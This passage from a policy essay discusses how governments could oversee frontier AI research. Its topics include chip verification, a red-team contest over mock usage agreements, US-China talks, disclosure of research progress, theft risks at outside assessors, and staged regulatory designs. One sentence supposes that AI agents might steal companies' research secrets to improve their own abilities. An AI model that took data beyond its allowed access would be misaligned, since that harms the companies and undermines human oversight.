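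Fist and colleagues would use several of these together and check whether the results agree. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work in the field. Equipment is another obstacle, since a single modern rack-scale system can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium that Fist and colleagues propose would share such hardware and eventually build a fully verifiable data centre.

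The consortium would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and signs mock agreements about how it may use the cluster. The organisers would award prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught and for proving that another team had broken one. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses early, although Fist and colleagues admit that an intelligence service would be a much stronger opponent than any contestant.

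Fist and colleagues' sample agreements suggest a limit to what the technology may be able to verify. Teams might promise to run models without training any, or never to run a particular set of weights. An agreement that allowed reinforcement learning only to make models better aligned would be much harder to verify, and they think it may be impossible even in principle. A tool can confirm which calculation a chip performed, but the same calculation can serve more than one purpose. This limit is a large part of why proposals for agreements between states so often focus on chips.

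None of these tools would help with an undeclared data centre. AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants countries to start limiting them now. Fist and colleagues leave the search for undeclared data centres to intelligence agencies, which also track nuclear material in support of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The plan has a political weakness too. Fist and colleagues concede that American government involvement could make other governments trust the tools less, but they think speed matters more. Moving fast may not save time in the end if China refuses to use the tools. They also want tighter controls on chip exports, to extend a US lead they estimate at about eight months and to strengthen the American bargaining position. But if the controls push China towards its own chips, verification features built into American chips won't cover them.

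Diplomacy has begun with easier steps. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

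Sharing test methods and incident warnings is closer to monitoring research than to counting chips. Rivals can do it now because neither has to prove anything to the other, but this also means either could leave out whatever it liked. Fist and colleagues want the dialogue to move on to common guidelines for automated research and verification tools both sides would accept. That may take a while, given that Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the US opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

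### Published progress and competitors

If METR reports that one company's research has doubled in speed, the company's competitors learn that a doubling is possible, even if they learn nothing about the methods. A board that was unsure about spending another billion dollars on AI researchers might then approve the spending, and a foreign government might decide that it is running out of time.

Fist and colleagues think companies can manage the sensitivity of most such information. They want companies to publish, among other things, how internal models perform on long tasks, how the companies divide their compute, and how much different methods contribute to progress. They think leading developers in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. They make an exception for new breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies don't yet understand.

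As precedents, they point out that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Both publications were good for science but also helped competitors build their own large models.

Secrecy can drive a race as well. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US built more of its own before satellite photographs showed that the US had been ahead all along. A company that wrongly believes its rival has automated everything may cut corners to catch up, and a credible report could correct that belief. So a blanket rule for or against publication makes little sense. The pace of research and the safety failures seem worth publishing in most cases, while companies could share the methods behind that pace only with the government.

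Compute-based oversight has a milder form of this problem. News of a giant data centre also encourages competitors to build, but companies announce their data centres anyway, and rivals can see them in satellite images.

### Assessors as targets for theft

Fist and colleagues expect companies' internal models and research advances to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services and rival companies as AI takes over more of the research. Even AI agents might try to steal them to improve their own abilities. If an assessor works with several companies, a thief could target the assessor instead of breaking into each company separately.

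Suppose each of four companies has a 5 per cent chance of losing its main research secrets in a given year. One assessor holds copies of all four companies' secrets and has a 10 per cent chance of losing them, because its security budget is smaller. On average, thieves would get 0.2 companies' secrets a year from the companies and 0.4 from the assessor, so adding the assessor triples the expected loss.

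Using four assessors, each with one company's secrets, would leave that average unchanged if each also had a 10 per cent chance of a breach. But if breaches are independent, the chance of losing all four companies' secrets in one year would fall from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent, while the chance of at least one breach would rise from 10 per cent to 34 per cent. Separate assessors would also find it harder to compare companies, and such comparisons are one of the main reasons to have outside assessors.

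It would be better for evaluators to work on a company's own computers, so that they don't need to take many of its secrets away with them. For testing the models, a government could use a highly secure data centre. Fist and colleagues cite an estimate by the research institute RAND that a small first one would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a full-scale version $277 million to $345 million. Fist and colleagues would keep it separate from the fully verifiable data centre, because some verification equipment gives attackers more ways in.

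Stolen compute records would do less harm than stolen records of a company's research and internal systems. A thief would learn how many chips the company has and perhaps where they are, which could help a saboteur but wouldn't help anyone train a better model.

### Combined designs

Most proposals use one kind of information to choose the companies and another to decide what those companies must do.

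| Proposal | What brings a company under the rules | What the company must then do | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heim and Koessler | A model's training compute | Test the model, with further duties that depend on the results | Compute is cheap to measure early, and tests are more precise |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Spending on AI research, possibly combined with compute | Meet duties that cover its risky activities as a whole | Companies change more slowly than models |
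| ARI | Training compute, and eventually a capability test | Report on automation in confidence and admit government examiners | Officials need figures that an auditor can check |
| AI Futures Project | Work at the frontier | Keep to fixed shares of compute, which the government adjusts as capabilities rise | Compute shares are easy to check and hard to abuse |
| Fist and colleagues | Existing laws and pending bills | Disclose how it manages risk, and publish research figures voluntarily | The measures are useful even if the danger proves small |

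Heim and Koessler's general rule for combining measures is that a crude measure should trigger only cheap duties. Suppose a compute threshold picks out 20 developers, four of which are doing dangerous research. If the law requires a notification that costs each developer $50,000, the total is $1 million, of which only $800,000 falls on the 16 harmless developers. If the law instead placed a $3 million team of evaluators in every company, it would cost $60 million, of which $48 million would be spent on harmless developers. If capability tests first narrowed the list to six, the teams would cost $18 million.

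Another proposal is to pair compute with the number of users, to catch the most widely used models. This would miss an internal model, which may have only a few hundred users and still do most of a company's research. For internal models, it would be better to pair compute with the share of research that AI performs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to start from spending because lawmakers, who are mostly generalists, can follow changes in companies more easily than changes in training methods. If a law combines spending with compute, covering companies that meet either test seems better for catching internal models, because it would include a laboratory that spends heavily on efficient methods as well as one that carries out a single enormous training run. However, two tests give companies more definitions to argue about.

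Supporters of research monitoring also disagree about what companies should be legally required to report. Fist and colleagues want the law to make companies disclose their risk management and report incidents, but not publish research figures. They hope employees will press their companies to publish those voluntarily. ARI would require reports on automation but keep them confidential. Voluntary publication is cheaper and informs the public directly, but the figures matter most when they are embarrassing, and a company can then stop publishing them.

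A law could combine these ideas in stages. Any company that has a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on research would file quarterly reports on its internal models and its use of AI in research. If AI led more than a quarter of that research, outside evaluators would check the company's reports against its compute records. A large unexplained gap would lead to a full audit. These figures are only illustrative, but working in stages would limit the expensive checks to a few companies, and the compute records would give evaluators a way to notice what a company had left out.

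Such a law would work reasonably well for large American companies, but it would miss small firms that distil strong models and couldn't bind foreign governments. For dangers that spread beyond the leading companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Fist and colleagues recommend much the same, partly because restrictions on leading US models gain only limited time. In August 2026, they estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year.
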